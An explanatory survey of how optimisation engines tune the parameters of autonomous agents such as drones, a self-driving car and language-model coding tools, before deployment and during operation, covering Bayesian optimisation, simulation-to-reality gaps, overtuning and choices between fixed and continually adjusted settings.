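# Tuning the parameters of autonomous agents before and during operation

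## What an optimisation engine adjusts and when

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include delivery drones, software that matches drivers to riders, and coding assistants that run on language models. An agent's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are its adjustable values, such as how strongly a drone corrects a tilt, the wording of an assistant's instructions, or the numbers inside a neural network. Engineers have traditionally set these values by experience and by trial and error. An optimisation engine is software that automates this trial and error. It changes the parameters, scores the resulting behaviour and keeps the changes that improve the score.

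Engineers can run an optimisation engine at design time, before the agent enters real use, or during operation, while people rely on it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller et al., 2026) makes much the same distinction between offline learning, which happens apart from the controller's operation, and online learning, which updates the system as it runs. The two can overlap. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo et al., 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent learns while deployed, and people analyse the records between or during deployments before releasing a revised version.

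### The loop and its notation

Nearly every method in the field is a variation on one loop. The engine proposes a parameter setting, and the agent runs with it for one episode, a bounded trial such as a single flight. A scoring rule turns the record of the episode into a number, and the engine uses this score and all earlier ones to choose the next setting.

Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, write the scoring step as

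J(θ) = l(τ_θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the whole parameter setting, so a controller with eight adjustable values has a θ of eight numbers. The trajectory τ_θ (tau) is the record of the agent's measurements and actions from the start of the episode to its end, and the subscript shows that this record depends on θ. The function l is the scoring rule, and J(θ) is the score, or performance measure. Stenger and colleagues treat J as a cost, so lower is better. Higher is better in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, so converting between the two conventions requires changing the sign of the score.

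The teaching example is a cart that must balance a pole while moving to commanded positions. Each episode lasts 30 seconds and includes three jumps in the commanded position. The rule l adds a measure of how far the system strays from its target to a measure of control effort, and averages the sum over all time steps. The example tunes one of the controller's four adjustable values, between −10 and −2. After three random trials and ten that the engine chose, its estimate of the best value was accurate despite substantial noise in the scores.

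That noise is why the goal has to refer to an average. Fly the same θ twice and the scores will differ, because of a gust or a slightly different start. Stenger and colleagues write the score of trial k as J_k = J̄(θ_k) + ε_k, where J̄ is the average a setting would get over many repetitions and ε_k is the luck of that one trial. The aim is then

θ* = argmin E[J(θ)]

which reads: find the setting, among all those the engineer allows, with the lowest expected cost. (E is the expectation, the same average that J̄ abbreviates.) An engine that kept whichever setting had the best single score would often be keeping luck. The advice in the survey is accordingly to pick the final setting by its estimated expected cost.

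The loop requires only that somebody can measure performance and that θ affects it. The engine needs no equations for the drone or the factory, and it can tune a proprietary controller whose inner workings the manufacturer keeps secret, hence the name "black-box" optimisation. But anything l leaves out has no influence on the search. If l ignores battery use, draining the battery does not worsen a setting's score.

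Language-model agents fit the same pattern, though the symbols are less strictly defined. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) writes the update as f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where a strategy f takes the current agent system Π, its trajectory τ and some feedback r, and produces a changed system Π′. The feedback may be a number or a written comment, so the "next θ" can be a rewritten paragraph. The survey's objective also adds up the scores on every task along the way, rather than scoring only the final version. That seems right for an agent already in use, because each trial is also real work for a user, such as a ride or a piece of code.

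### Gains, learning settings, instructions and weights

The difficulty of the search depends largely on what θ contains. θ is smallest when it contains only controller gains. The controller measures an error, multiplies it by a gain and applies the result as a correction. Stenger and colleagues put the number of free values in established types of controller at typically fewer than ten, and a few tens of trials may be enough to tune them. Software can change a gain at any moment by overwriting a number.

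The settings of a learning algorithm affect an agent's behaviour indirectly, through training. A learning rate sets the step size of each update in a neural network's training, and other settings fix the layout of the network or the weight of each term in its reward. There are usually few of these settings, but the engine gets a score only after a training run, so they mostly change at design time. Even controllers that adjust themselves have such settings, so one engine can end up tuning another.

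An agent that runs on a language model also has parameters written in ordinary prose. Gao and colleagues divide what can change in such an agent into the model, its context (the prompt, or written instructions, and the memory), its tools, and the architecture that decides which component works when. The method in *EvoTest* (2025) changes the prompt, the memory, the tool-use routines and some numerical settings between attempts at a task. A prompt has no fixed number of dimensions, and its wording cannot be increased by 5 per cent, so a search that relies on small numerical steps needs a substitute for them.

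Network weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A network that controls a machine has thousands or millions of them, and a large language model has billions. Changing them can damage skills the agent already had. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and other embodied agents, therefore calls for offline updates, version control and regression testing (checks that the old skills survived). This makes the update cycle slow, though its length varies a lot. According to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) in *Position*, most providers of large language models release new ones every few months, while the developers of the code-completion tool Cursor Tab take one and a half to two hours to get from a deployed model to the data for the next update.

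An engineer can also let the engine adjust only a small part of a network. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a drone adjusted 100 values during flight, while its network had about 100 times as many weights. The total number of parameters is therefore only loosely related to the speed of change, and the relevant count is the number of values the engine may adjust.

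### The fast loop and the slow loop

Tuning an agent involves two loops. In the fast loop, the agent senses and acts while θ stays fixed. In the slow loop, the engine changes θ based on a past stretch of that behaviour or a prediction of the next one. Control engineers have long drawn the process this way. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020), for example, shows a regular feedback loop with a parameter adjustment loop around it.

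The speeds vary widely between agents. In *TACO*, Sanghvi, Folk and colleagues (2025) flew a small drone using position readings that arrived 100 times a second, and their engine changed the drone's gains twice a second. In Cursor Tab, the fast loop handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the slow one takes a couple of hours.

An optimisation engine changes θ more slowly than the agent acts because a score is informative about θ only if θ stayed fixed while the agent produced the behaviour being scored. If the gains change halfway through a manoeuvre, the score reflects both settings. In *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström mention analysing self-adjusting controllers by averaging, which also assumes that the parameters change slowly.

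### One kind of gain, tuned in three places

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, shows how the same kind of gain can be set at different stages. The proportional gain, for example, multiplies the present error. According to the *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)*, part of the documentation for the widely used PX4 autopilot, the drone oscillates if this gain is too high and responds slowly if it is too low, so the right value lies somewhere in between.

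An optimisation engine can tune parameters in a simulator before operation. Sanghvi and colleagues simulated a drone controller with eight gains on 50 smooth test paths. With gains that a practitioner had set by hand, five flights failed, and the drone strayed from its path by an average of 0.44 metres in the rest. The researchers then used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that chooses its trials with a statistical model, to find one fixed set of gains for each path. The average error fell to 0.20 metres, and no flights failed. The search took about 45 minutes on a server for all 50 paths, which is acceptable at design time but far too slow during flight.

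Gains tuned in simulation may not suit the real drone. PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Basic)* warns that relatively small changes in hardware or assembly, such as different motors, can shift the best gains. The real drone therefore needs a test flight. In the procedure from PX4's *Auto-tuning (Multicopter)*, the pilot hovers a few metres up while the software disturbs the drone slightly about each axis, fits a simple model to the response and calculates new gains. This takes around 40 seconds. By default, the new gains take effect only after landing, and the pilot then takes off carefully to try them. PX4's controller differs from the one Sanghvi and colleagues simulated, but its gains serve a similar purpose. The tuning loop is shorter here because a single experiment and a calculation replace most of the trial and error.

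The engine can also keep tuning in service. Every half-second, the engine of Sanghvi and colleagues picks new values for the eight gains to suit the next second of the path. There is no time to fly the candidates, so a neural network trained at design time on 8 million simulated examples predicts the score of each one. In simulation, the average error on the 50 paths was 0.18 metres, barely better than with the fixed setting for each path. On a faster set of paths the difference was larger, 0.30 metres against 0.40, and each method had one failed flight.

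On a real drone, with a different controller that also had proportional gains, the engine cut the average error by 5 centimetres compared with hand-tuned values. The real drone was less agile than the simulated one, and the network's training had not accounted for this difference.

Retuning helped here because the task varied, even though nothing on the drone had worn out or broken. In a separate simulation, gains tuned for a slow path gave an error of 0.012 metres on that path and 0.75 metres on a very fast one of similar shape. Gains tuned for the very fast path gave errors of 0.28 metres on that path and 0.087 metres on the slow one.

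Tuning before and during operation can also be combined. In *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026), the engine chooses gains during flight, but only from a finite library of gains, each of which keeps the drone within safe bounds.

### Drift, exploration and proxies

Drift is change over time in the environment, the agent's hardware or the goal that makes old settings work less well. Behdin and colleagues give seasons, ageing parts and revised regulations as examples. They add that the agent's own actions can also cause drift, as when a recommender that keeps suggesting one sort of content changes what its users like. When an extra payload raised the total mass of the drone with the 100 adjustable numbers by 35 per cent, the drone followed its test paths more closely with the adjustment switched on than with it off.

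Some agents do not need adjustment during operation. Gazi and colleagues cite a racing agent for the game Gran Turismo that was trained entirely in simulation and then ran with fixed weights. This worked partly because the simulator was accurate and the core task stayed the same.

Exploration means trying settings whose performance is uncertain to learn about them. A bad guess wastes computing time in a simulator, but in operation it can cause a crash or lead a patient to delete a health app after too many badly judged messages.

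A proxy is a performance measure that stands in for what people want and can diverge from it. Most of the scores available during operation without extra work are proxies. Behdin and colleagues list user engagement, completed rides and the rate at which programmers accept suggestions, all of which are easier to measure than whether anyone was well served.

### A short history

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to the autopilots of the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft began to meet too wide a range of conditions for constant gains. In 1957 Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it, which is the loop described above. By 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum had pointed out that a controller facing uncertainty must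 probe the system as well as steer it, an early argument for exploration.

Åström dates industrial trials of self-tuning regulators, at a Swedish paper mill and on an ore crusher, to 1973. Commercial products such as ASEA's Novatune followed in the 1980s. Black-box tuning later became a general computing service. Google's Vizier, which its developers described in 2017, has since optimised parameters for more than 70 million problems, according to a count cited by Stenger and colleagues.

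The newest approach is to update an agent's decision rule using data from live use. Lyft deployed a matching system of this kind in 2021, the first documented case in the ride-hailing industry according to Behdin and colleagues. By 2025, Cursor was retraining the language model behind Cursor Tab on users' responses several times a day.

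## Tuning an agent before deployment

At design time an engineer can try settings that might fail, because nobody depends on the agent yet. The natural order is to choose the parameters and their ranges, define an episode, write the scoring function, choose an optimiser, run it, and check the best settings it finds. The early steps matter most, because they limit what any optimiser can find.

### Parameters, ranges and episodes

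Engineers rarely tune every parameter they could. *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Zhao, Pfefferkorn et al., 2025) describes tuning a self-driving Volkswagen Golf to follow a planned path around an oval test track. The car has one controller for speed and another for steering. Engineers can usually tune the speed controller by hand in a reasonable time, so the optimiser tuned only the steering controller, which has six parameters.

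A calculation can sometimes reduce the number of parameters to search. *Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) tuned four gains on a real cart that balances a pole by searching over only two numbers. These set the priorities in a standard design calculation, the linear-quadratic regulator, which computes all four gains from a simplified model of the cart. Every candidate can therefore at least balance the simplified cart, but the optimiser can never reach a combination of gains that the calculation does not return.

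Search ranges are easy to set too narrowly. *AGENTFORGE* (Fernandes and Oulasvirta, 2024) tuned 12 settings of an agent that learns to land a simulated spacecraft from screen images. In the best result from one of its optimisers, particle swarm, ten of the 12 values were exactly at the upper limit of their range. A best value at the limit suggests that better values lie beyond it, although particle swarm can also get stuck at a boundary. The usual response is to widen the range and search again, unless the limit is physical.

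It is also hard to know beforehand which parameters matter. When Fernandes and Oulasvirta tuned only the layout of the agent's neural networks, the best average reward was −32. Tuning the other settings with the layout fixed gave 174, and tuning everything together gave 172. Tuning the layout added nothing here, and each trial took about three hours on a graphics card.

The episode should resemble the agent's real work, including its difficult parts. On the Golf, an episode was one lap along a path planned close to the limit of the tyres' grip, where poor steering has visible effects. If the car strayed more than 3 metres from the path, the run ended.

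A run that ends early still needs a score. Zhao and colleagues gave every failed lap on the real car a fixed score of 1, far higher than a good lap's score (lower is better). This is simple, but it makes the score jump at the border between success and failure, and the statistical models that most engineers use for tuning are designed for scores that change smoothly. Stenger and colleagues describe gentler options, such as using the data from before the crash or replacing the missing score with a pessimistic prediction.

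### Writing the score

The score for the Golf was a weighted sum:

J(θ) = e + 3h + 0.03s

Here e is the car's sideways distance from the path, h is its heading error, and s is the angular acceleration of the steering. Each is a root mean square over the lap (the square root of the average squared value), so large values count disproportionately. Without the last term, the formula would not penalize jerky steering. The weights 1, 3 and 0.03 express the engineers' preferences and could not have been derived from measurements.

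The weight given to each objective can determine which setting is chosen, as an invented example shows. Suppose that setting P of a controller has an error of 2 and uses 10 units of energy, while setting Q has an error of 4 and uses 5 units. If the score is error plus w times energy, and lower is better, P scores 2 + 10w and Q scores 4 + 5w. The scores are equal at w = 0.4. P is better at w = 0.3, with a score of 5 against 5.5, but Q is better at w = 0.5, with 6.5 against 7. The weight is the amount of extra error considered acceptable to save one unit of energy. Engineers seldom know this amount in advance, and its numerical value depends on the units used for energy.

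A hard constraint sets a limit on a quantity instead of weighting it in the score. If the engineer asks for the smallest error with at most 6 units of energy, Q is the better choice because P exceeds the limit. If the limit rises to 10, P is better. Limits work well for requirements imposed from outside, such as a maximum temperature in a chemical process. They can also make a score that measures only one goal usable. Stenger and colleagues point out that minimizing energy use with no limit on tracking error would set all the gains to zero and produce a controller that does nothing.

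Since trials are noisy, engineers usually state such a limit as a probability:

Pr(g(θ) ≤ g_max) ≥ α

In words, the measured quantity g must stay below its maximum with a probability of at least α. If g can be calculated without a trial, the optimiser can skip the forbidden settings. Otherwise it needs a second statistical model to predict g. A common method then multiplies a setting's expected improvement by the probability that g stays below its maximum. Only the final setting has to meet this constraint, so trials along the way may exceed the limit. This is often acceptable on a test bench but seldom on a running system.

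The engineer can also postpone the choice between error and energy. A setting belongs to the Pareto set, the set of best compromises, if no other setting is at least as good on every measure and better on one. P and Q both belong to it. A setting with an error of 5 and an energy use of 6 does not, because Q is better on both. Setting S, with an error of 3 and an energy use of 8, also belongs to the set, but no weight w gives it the lowest weighted sum. Its sum, 3 + 8w, is below P's only when w is above 0.5, and below Q's only when w is below one third. An engineer who tried every weight would therefore miss S, which might be the compromise customers prefer. But finding a whole range of compromises generally takes more trials than finding one winner, and someone still has to pick from them.

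Some qualities, such as ride comfort, are hard to express as a formula, but people can watch two runs and say which they prefer. The optimiser estimates a hidden score assumed to underlie these answers and chooses the next pair to show. Stenger and colleagues expect people to find comparing runs much easier than rating each one on a numerical scale. Comparisons also avoid the common problem of engineers replacing manual tuning of the controller with manual tuning of the score's weights. However, each comparison provides little information, and the result reflects the preferences of whoever made the comparisons.

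These approaches work well together. A sensible default is to turn every real requirement into a limit, use a weighted sum for the remaining objectives, and then rerun the search with a few different weights to see whether the best parameters change.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses its trials

Bayesian optimisation is designed for trials that are slow, costly and noisy. It uses computing time to choose each setting so that fewer trials are needed. The choice relies on a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. This model is usually a Gaussian process.

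A Gaussian process treats the average cost of each setting as unknown, and assumes that the costs of any group of settings jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The engineer's assumptions before the first trial form the prior, which consists of a mean m, often a constant, and a kernel k(θ, θ′), which gives the covariance between the costs of two settings. In the usual kernels, the covariance falls as the settings move apart, so nearby settings have similar costs and a trial of one setting gives little information about distant ones. A length scale controls how quickly the covariance falls.

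After some trials, the rules of probability turn the prior into a posterior, with a new mean and variance for every setting:

μ(θ) = m + kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹(J − m)

σ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k

J is the list of scores so far, and k (without brackets) lists the covariances between θ and the settings already tried. K holds the covariances among those tried settings, σ_n² is the variance of the noise in one trial, and I is the identity matrix. The first formula starts from the prior mean and shifts it towards the observed scores, with trials near θ counting most. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the reduction due to the trials. For a given kernel and noise level, the uncertainty depends on which settings were tried but not on their scores, which do not appear in the second formula.

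With a single trial, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose the prior mean is 6, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the trial scored 5. For a neighbouring setting whose covariance with the tried one is 0.8, the new mean is 6 − 0.8/1.25 = 5.36. The new variance is 1 − 0.64/1.25 = 0.488, a standard deviation of about 0.7. For a distant setting with a covariance of 0.1, the mean moves only to 5.92 and the standard deviation stays close to 1. The estimate for the tried setting itself is 5.2 rather than 5, because some of the good score may have been luck.

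An acquisition function uses these predictions to choose the next setting, by rating how useful a trial of each would be. One of the simplest rules, the lower confidence bound, picks the setting with the lowest value of μ − βσ, where μ is the predicted cost and σ is its standard deviation. For example, with β = 2, a setting with a predicted cost of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 5.0 − 0.4 = 4.6, while one with a predicted cost of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 0.9 scores 5.4 − 1.8 = 3.6. The optimiser tries the second, despite its higher predicted cost, because it could plausibly turn out much better. With β below about 0.57, it would try the first. A larger β therefore favours exploration, which means trying uncertain settings, over exploitation, which means staying near settings that already look good.

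Other rules don't use this parameter. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a setting is predicted to beat the lowest cost so far, counting worse results as zero. Max-value entropy search selects the trial expected to give the most information about the lowest achievable cost. Stenger and colleagues suggest this second rule as a starting point for noisy problems with few parameters.

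The complete algorithm has 12 lines in their version. In words:

1. Choose a few starting settings, either at random or spread evenly over the range.
2. Run one episode with each and record its score.
3. Store the pairs of settings and scores in a data set.
4. Set a counter k to the number of episodes so far.
5. Start the loop.
6. Fit the Gaussian process to all the data, including its length scales and noise level.
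7. Find the setting with the highest acquisition value.
8. Run an episode with that setting and record its score.
9. Add the new pair to the data set.
10. Increase k by one.
11. Go back to line 6, unless the budget has run out or another stopping rule applies.
12. Return the setting that the final model estimates to be best.

Line 7 is itself an optimisation problem, but it only queries the model, so a computer can compare thousands of candidates without running the machine. For line 1, Stenger and colleagues recommend about d + 4 starting settings, where d is the number of parameters. They also advise scaling every parameter from 0 to 1. In line 6, they combine the data with rough prior ranges for the length scales and the noise, because estimates from only a handful of trials can otherwise be absurd.

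Their cart-pole example, which searches for a single gain, illustrates the loop. After three random trials, the model predicted low costs near the lower end of the range, where it was also very uncertain. The optimiser soon tried the lower limit, −10, then ran two trials near the best-scoring gain so far. By the fifth step, the model's predicted optimum was only a local one, and the acquisition function placed the next trial in a different part of the range. By the tenth step, the model estimated the cost well near the best gain.

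The choice of acquisition function may matter less than the attention it gets in the literature suggests. Stenger and colleagues also ran a small benchmark in which a simulated cart had to swing its pole upright, with four parameters to tune, 40 trials and 20 repetitions per method. The median final cost was 4,310 with a version of expected improvement, 4,321 with max-value entropy search and 4,357 with a confidence bound, and these differences were not statistically significant. Spreading the 40 trials evenly without any model gave 4,647, which was only about 8 per cent worse than the best method, though that difference was significant.

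### What engineers have tuned this way

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies of Bayesian optimisation on physical machines. They searched 22 leading control and robotics journals and conferences for papers that named the method in the title or abstract, and added some from elsewhere without claiming to be exhaustive. They included only studies that appeared in 2025 or earlier and ran every trial on hardware.

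Walking and other locomotion made up the largest group, with 28 studies. Another 26 used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones. Robot arms and grippers accounted for 17, and so did medical devices, among them exoskeletons and powered prostheses. In these devices, short tuning sessions matter because a person is wearing the machine. There were 11 studies of industrial equipment such as machine tools and particle accelerators, and five of vehicles. (A few studies count in more than one group.)

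Of the 110 studies, 57 used the plain method, with one score and no extensions. Another 16 used safe exploration, ten dealt with unknown constraints, and only seven looked for a Pareto set and three used pairwise preferences. The vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters, whereas simulated benchmarks in the research literature often have more than 100.

The review shows that plain Bayesian optimisation can tune a few parameters on many kinds of machine. It cannot show how often the method fails, because failed attempts are less likely to be published. It also cannot rank the method against alternatives, because it covers only studies that used Bayesian optimisation. Stenger and colleagues themselves say that rigorous comparisons are scarce.

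### When another optimiser is better

A calculation can set some controllers' gains without a search, as in PX4's auto-tuner. Classical methods of this kind did not apply to the Golf's steering controller, because its hand-written rules depart from the standard form.

Evolutionary search is the better choice when trials run quickly. A typical version draws a batch of settings from a normal distribution, scores them, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones, and repeats. It has no surrogate model to fit, and a simulator can run each batch in parallel. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process surrogate grows with the cube of the number of trials. If a simulated episode takes a few milliseconds, fitting the model takes more time than it saves.

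The balance was reversed for the spacecraft agent, whose trials took three hours each. Fernandes and Oulasvirta gave each method about 400 trials. Random search reached an average reward of 84, particle swarm 119 and Bayesian optimisation 172. Particle swarm, in which each candidate moves towards the best settings found so far, improved fastest at the start. Their Bayesian method used a surrogate that copes better with many parameters than the Gaussian process does. They compared the methods on only one game, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

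Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network, is preferable when nobody can write down a suitable controller with a few adjustable values, as with a robot that has to pick objects out of a bin using camera images. No setting of ten gains will do this, and Bayesian optimisation is limited by the controller it tunes. However, deep reinforcement learning usually needs millions of interactions, according to Stenger and colleagues, compared with tens of trials for a well-chosen controller.

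The two also work together, as in the spacecraft agent, which learned by deep reinforcement learning with settings that the optimiser chose.

### Why simulators mislead

Millions of interactions are practical only in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, and that drones trained in them have beaten human champions at racing. But every simulator simplifies reality. It may treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid and its motors as instantaneous, and it seldom includes the drop in battery voltage when several motors draw a lot of power at once. Simulated sensor noise also tends to be more regular than real noise. Some differences are unrelated to physics. For example, a real robot may have a safety system that stops it at a virtual wall, or firmware that smooths its commands in ways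 the manufacturer does not disclose.

Aljalbout and colleagues separate these differences, which they call the reality gap, from the performance gap:

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

The performance gap is the difference between the scores of the same policy π (the agent's decision rule) in simulation and in reality. Distinguishing this gap from the simulator's errors is useful because the simulator does not have to be perfect. A policy that tolerates varying friction will perform similarly in both even if the simulated friction is wrong. A small performance gap does not show that a policy works well, because a policy that fails equally badly in both has no gap.

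Optimising in simulation tends to widen the gap between simulated and real performance. A simulator's errors make some settings look worse than they are and others better, and a search for the best score is more likely to pick settings that look better than they are. In the worst case, the policy scores well because of the errors, for example by relying on contact forces that no real object would produce.

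Errors in the scores are harmful when they vary with θ. An error that shifts every score by the same amount is harmless because it leaves the ranking of the settings unchanged. On the Golf, Zhao and colleagues compared three settings in real laps, where a lower score is better. The hand-tuned setting scored 0.351, the best setting from simulation scored 0.282, and the best setting from trials on the car scored 0.258. Simulation alone therefore delivered about three quarters of the improvement. The last two settings still differed a lot, with the second parameter, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.00 in the setting from simulation and 0.52 in the one from trials on the car.

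Engineers can narrow the gap between the simulator and reality by measuring the real machine and correcting the simulator's masses, delays and friction. If the simulator's basic assumptions are wrong, they can train a model to predict its remaining errors. They can also make the agent robust by training it in many randomly varied versions of the simulator, which is called domain randomisation. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend both improving the simulator and randomising it, then testing on the real system, adjusting the simulator based on the results, and training again.

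### Combining simulation with hardware trials

Simulated and real trials can also feed the same surrogate model. Zhao and colleagues did this in two stages, to match the way car makers already work. They ran 80 simulated trials, the first 40 spread out to learn the general shape of the cost and the rest concentrated where the cost looked low. For the real car they then used the model

J_real(θ) = ρ J_sim(θ) + δ(θ)

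in which ρ is a scaling factor and δ is a second Gaussian process for whatever the simulator gets wrong. Every lap on the real car improves the estimate of δ, while the simulated data stay as they are.

In a test run entirely in simulation, with a deliberately altered car model in place of the simulator, this approach came within about 0.01 of the lowest cost in ten trials, faster than a search without the earlier data. It still helped, though less, when a tyre parameter was wrong by 10 per cent. The test on the real car is harder to interpret. Using only simulated data, the optimiser chose a good first trial, but none of the 16 later trials improved on it, and in five of them the car failed to complete the lap.

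Marco and colleagues let the optimiser switch back and forth. Before each trial it chooses both a setting and a place to test it, by maximising

E[ΔH] / t

H is the entropy of the model's estimate of the best setting, a measure of how spread out that estimate is. E[ΔH] is the expected reduction in entropy from a trial, and t is the time the trial takes. For the cart-pole, a simulation took 1 second and a hardware trial took 30 seconds, so a simulation was the better choice whenever it was expected to give more than a thirtieth of the information from a hardware trial. In one run, the optimiser used the real cart only at steps 10 and 14, after simulations had shown which settings would make the pole fall.

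Over ten runs, the combined method needed an average of 2.7 hardware trials and 11.9 simulations. A search on hardware alone needed 3.5 trials, so the saving was modest. The final controllers differed more, with those from the combined method 33 per cent better on average. Much of that difference probably came from four of the ten hardware-only runs, which ended without a controller that could balance the pole.

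Simulation can also change the space in which the optimiser searches. In *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots*, Rai, Antonova and Meier (2018) simulated walking controllers and used the results to group settings by the behaviour they produce. Two settings with very different numbers then count as neighbours if they make the robot walk in a similar way. According to Stenger and colleagues, this reduced one search from 50 parameters to two. The method still worked across the range of increasingly crude simulators that Rai and colleagues tried.

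### Why the winning score is too good

The best score in a search usually overstates how well the chosen setting will do later. If ten settings all have a true average score of 5, where lower is better, and the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 4.2 on average. Each measurement is sound by itself, but picking the lowest favors scores that noise has reduced.

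The general argument is short. Let Ĵ(θ) be a noisy estimate of the cost that is correct on average. The lowest estimate can never exceed the estimate for any particular setting, so its average cannot exceed that setting's true cost. This holds for every setting, including the best one, and therefore

E[min Ĵ(θ)] ≤ min E[Ĵ(θ)]

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same inequality to simulators, with rewards in place of costs. If the engineer's guesses about mass or friction are wrong, the best simulated score is too high on average, even when the guesses are too low as often as they are too high.

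A search can pick the best setting even when that setting's score is inflated. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) studied when it fails to. They reanalysed seven collections of tuning runs for ordinary prediction models, in which every setting had both a validation score, which guided the search, and a score on separate test data. Their measure, relative overtuning, compares the final winner's test error with the lowest test error among all settings that had the best validation score so far at some point in the search. Suppose the first setting has a test error of 0.20, a later leader 0.15 and the final winner 0.16. The search reduced the error by 0.05 and then lost 0.01 of that improvement, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the winner has a higher test error than the first setting.

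Among the runs in which tuning brought a noticeable gain at some point, about 60 per cent showed no overtuning and about 10 per cent had a value above 1. Overtuning was rare in some collections and common in others, and it was worst with small data sets. These runs did not tune agents, but overtuning can occur whenever settings are chosen by noisy scores, so controllers tuned on a few short trials are probably prone to it too.

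The remedy that worked best for Schneider and colleagues was to repeat the validation on different splits of the data, which made each score less noisy. For an agent, the equivalent is to score each setting over more episodes and more varied conditions. Averaging n independent episodes divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so the 300 landings behind each score of the spacecraft agent reduced it about 17-fold. On hardware, running that many episodes soon becomes impractical. One can instead pick the winner as Stenger and colleagues do, by the posterior mean estimate of expected cost, which uses neighbouring trials to correct for a lucky score.

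The winner then needs a held-out test, whose results the optimiser never uses. This test runs the winner and the old hand-tuned setting through the same new episodes, with different starting conditions, on the real machine if the tuning took place in simulation. Checking the recorded movements also helps, since a controller can score well while shaking in a way that nobody thought to penalise. The test is fair only if it plays no part in the choice. If an engineer tests five finalists and keeps the best, the winning test score is again the lowest of several noisy numbers. The Golf's 0.258 was the lowest of 17, so it is probably a little too low, and a few more laps with the same six values would give a fairer figure.

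## Choosing between fixed settings and adjustment in operation

Once a tuned setting has passed its held-out test, the engineer can keep it permanently, or prepare several settings and let software choose among them according to measured conditions. The engineer can also repeat the tuning from time to time, or let the engine keep adjusting the agent while it works. The choice depends largely on how quickly a good setting becomes outdated, and on how much effort and risk it takes to find a better one while people rely on the agent.

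### Four ways to treat a tuned setting

With a fixed setting, all the data come from before deployment, and testers can examine the version that people will use. Nobody is exposed to a bad trial during operation. The obvious weakness is that a fixed setting does not adjust to drift.

Control engineers use the term "gain scheduling" for choosing settings from a table. An aircraft's flight computer, for example, measures altitude and speed and looks up the gains that engineers prepared for those conditions. Sanghvi and colleagues simulated a drone whose gains for a slow path worked badly on a very fast one. A two-row table, with the row chosen by commanded speed, would have avoided most of the error.

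With a table of settings, the agent adjusts as soon as the measurement changes, and it needs no trials in operation. But engineers have to tune and test every row, and also test the transitions, because the agent can behave badly while the software switches between two settings that are each stable. A table also can't adjust for a change that no sensor detects or that nobody foresaw.

Filling the table takes many trials if engineers tune each row from scratch. Contextual tuning saves some of them by fitting one surrogate model to all the conditions together. The score becomes J(θ, c), where c is the context, such as a drone's payload, and the engine looks for

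θ*(c) = argmin E[J(θ, c)]

which is the best setting for each context. A common kernel multiplies the similarity of two settings by the similarity of two contexts. If the settings have a correlation of 0.8 and the payloads one of 0.9, then a trial of one setting with one payload has a correlation of 0.72 with a trial of the other setting with the other payload. The engine can therefore make a rough prediction for a payload that the drone has never carried.

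Periodic retuning repeats the design-time tuning with fresh data, on set dates or when a monitor shows that performance has dropped. Performance declines between rounds, but each round produces one new version, which testers can compare with the old one before anyone depends on it.

In continual adjustment, the engine keeps changing the parameters in response to the latest scores rather than in rounds, so it needs trustworthy scores for as long as the agent runs. Testers cannot examine every version beforehand, so they have to test the rule that makes the changes and then watch what it does.

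The engine also has to keep exploring, and some of its trials will be bad. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that at the SuperKEKB collider in Japan, varying the injection settings freely over a wide range can increase the unwanted background from the injected beam enough to trigger a beam abort. The trade-off is different for agents that deal with people, such as the phone apps Gazi and colleagues discuss, which learn when to send someone a health message. Data from earlier users may fit a new user badly, which is a reason to keep learning, but each user offers only a few occasions to learn from.

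| Option | Data needed | Testing burden | Exploration cost | Response to drift | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | Trials before deployment | One thorough test | None in operation | None | Nothing to reverse |
| Table of settings | Trials across the expected conditions, plus a live measurement of the condition | Every row and the transitions | None in operation | Immediate if a sensor detects the change and the table covers it | Lock one row or restore the old table |
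| Periodic retuning | Fresh data for each round | One test per round | Confined to the rounds | Delayed until the next round | Restore the previous version |
| Continual adjustment | A trustworthy score throughout operation | The adjustment rule, then constant monitoring | Usually small per trial, but permanent | Fast if scores arrive quickly | Return to a backup, which may itself be out of date |

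### The case for continual adjustment

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. They call a deployment measurable if the agent is too limited to find or store the best behaviour for every situation it will meet, but still receives a score for what it does. Any decision rule such an agent settles on will be wrong somewhere, and the scores show where, but an agent that has stopped learning doesn't use them. They exempt problems that a program can solve completely, such as checkers.

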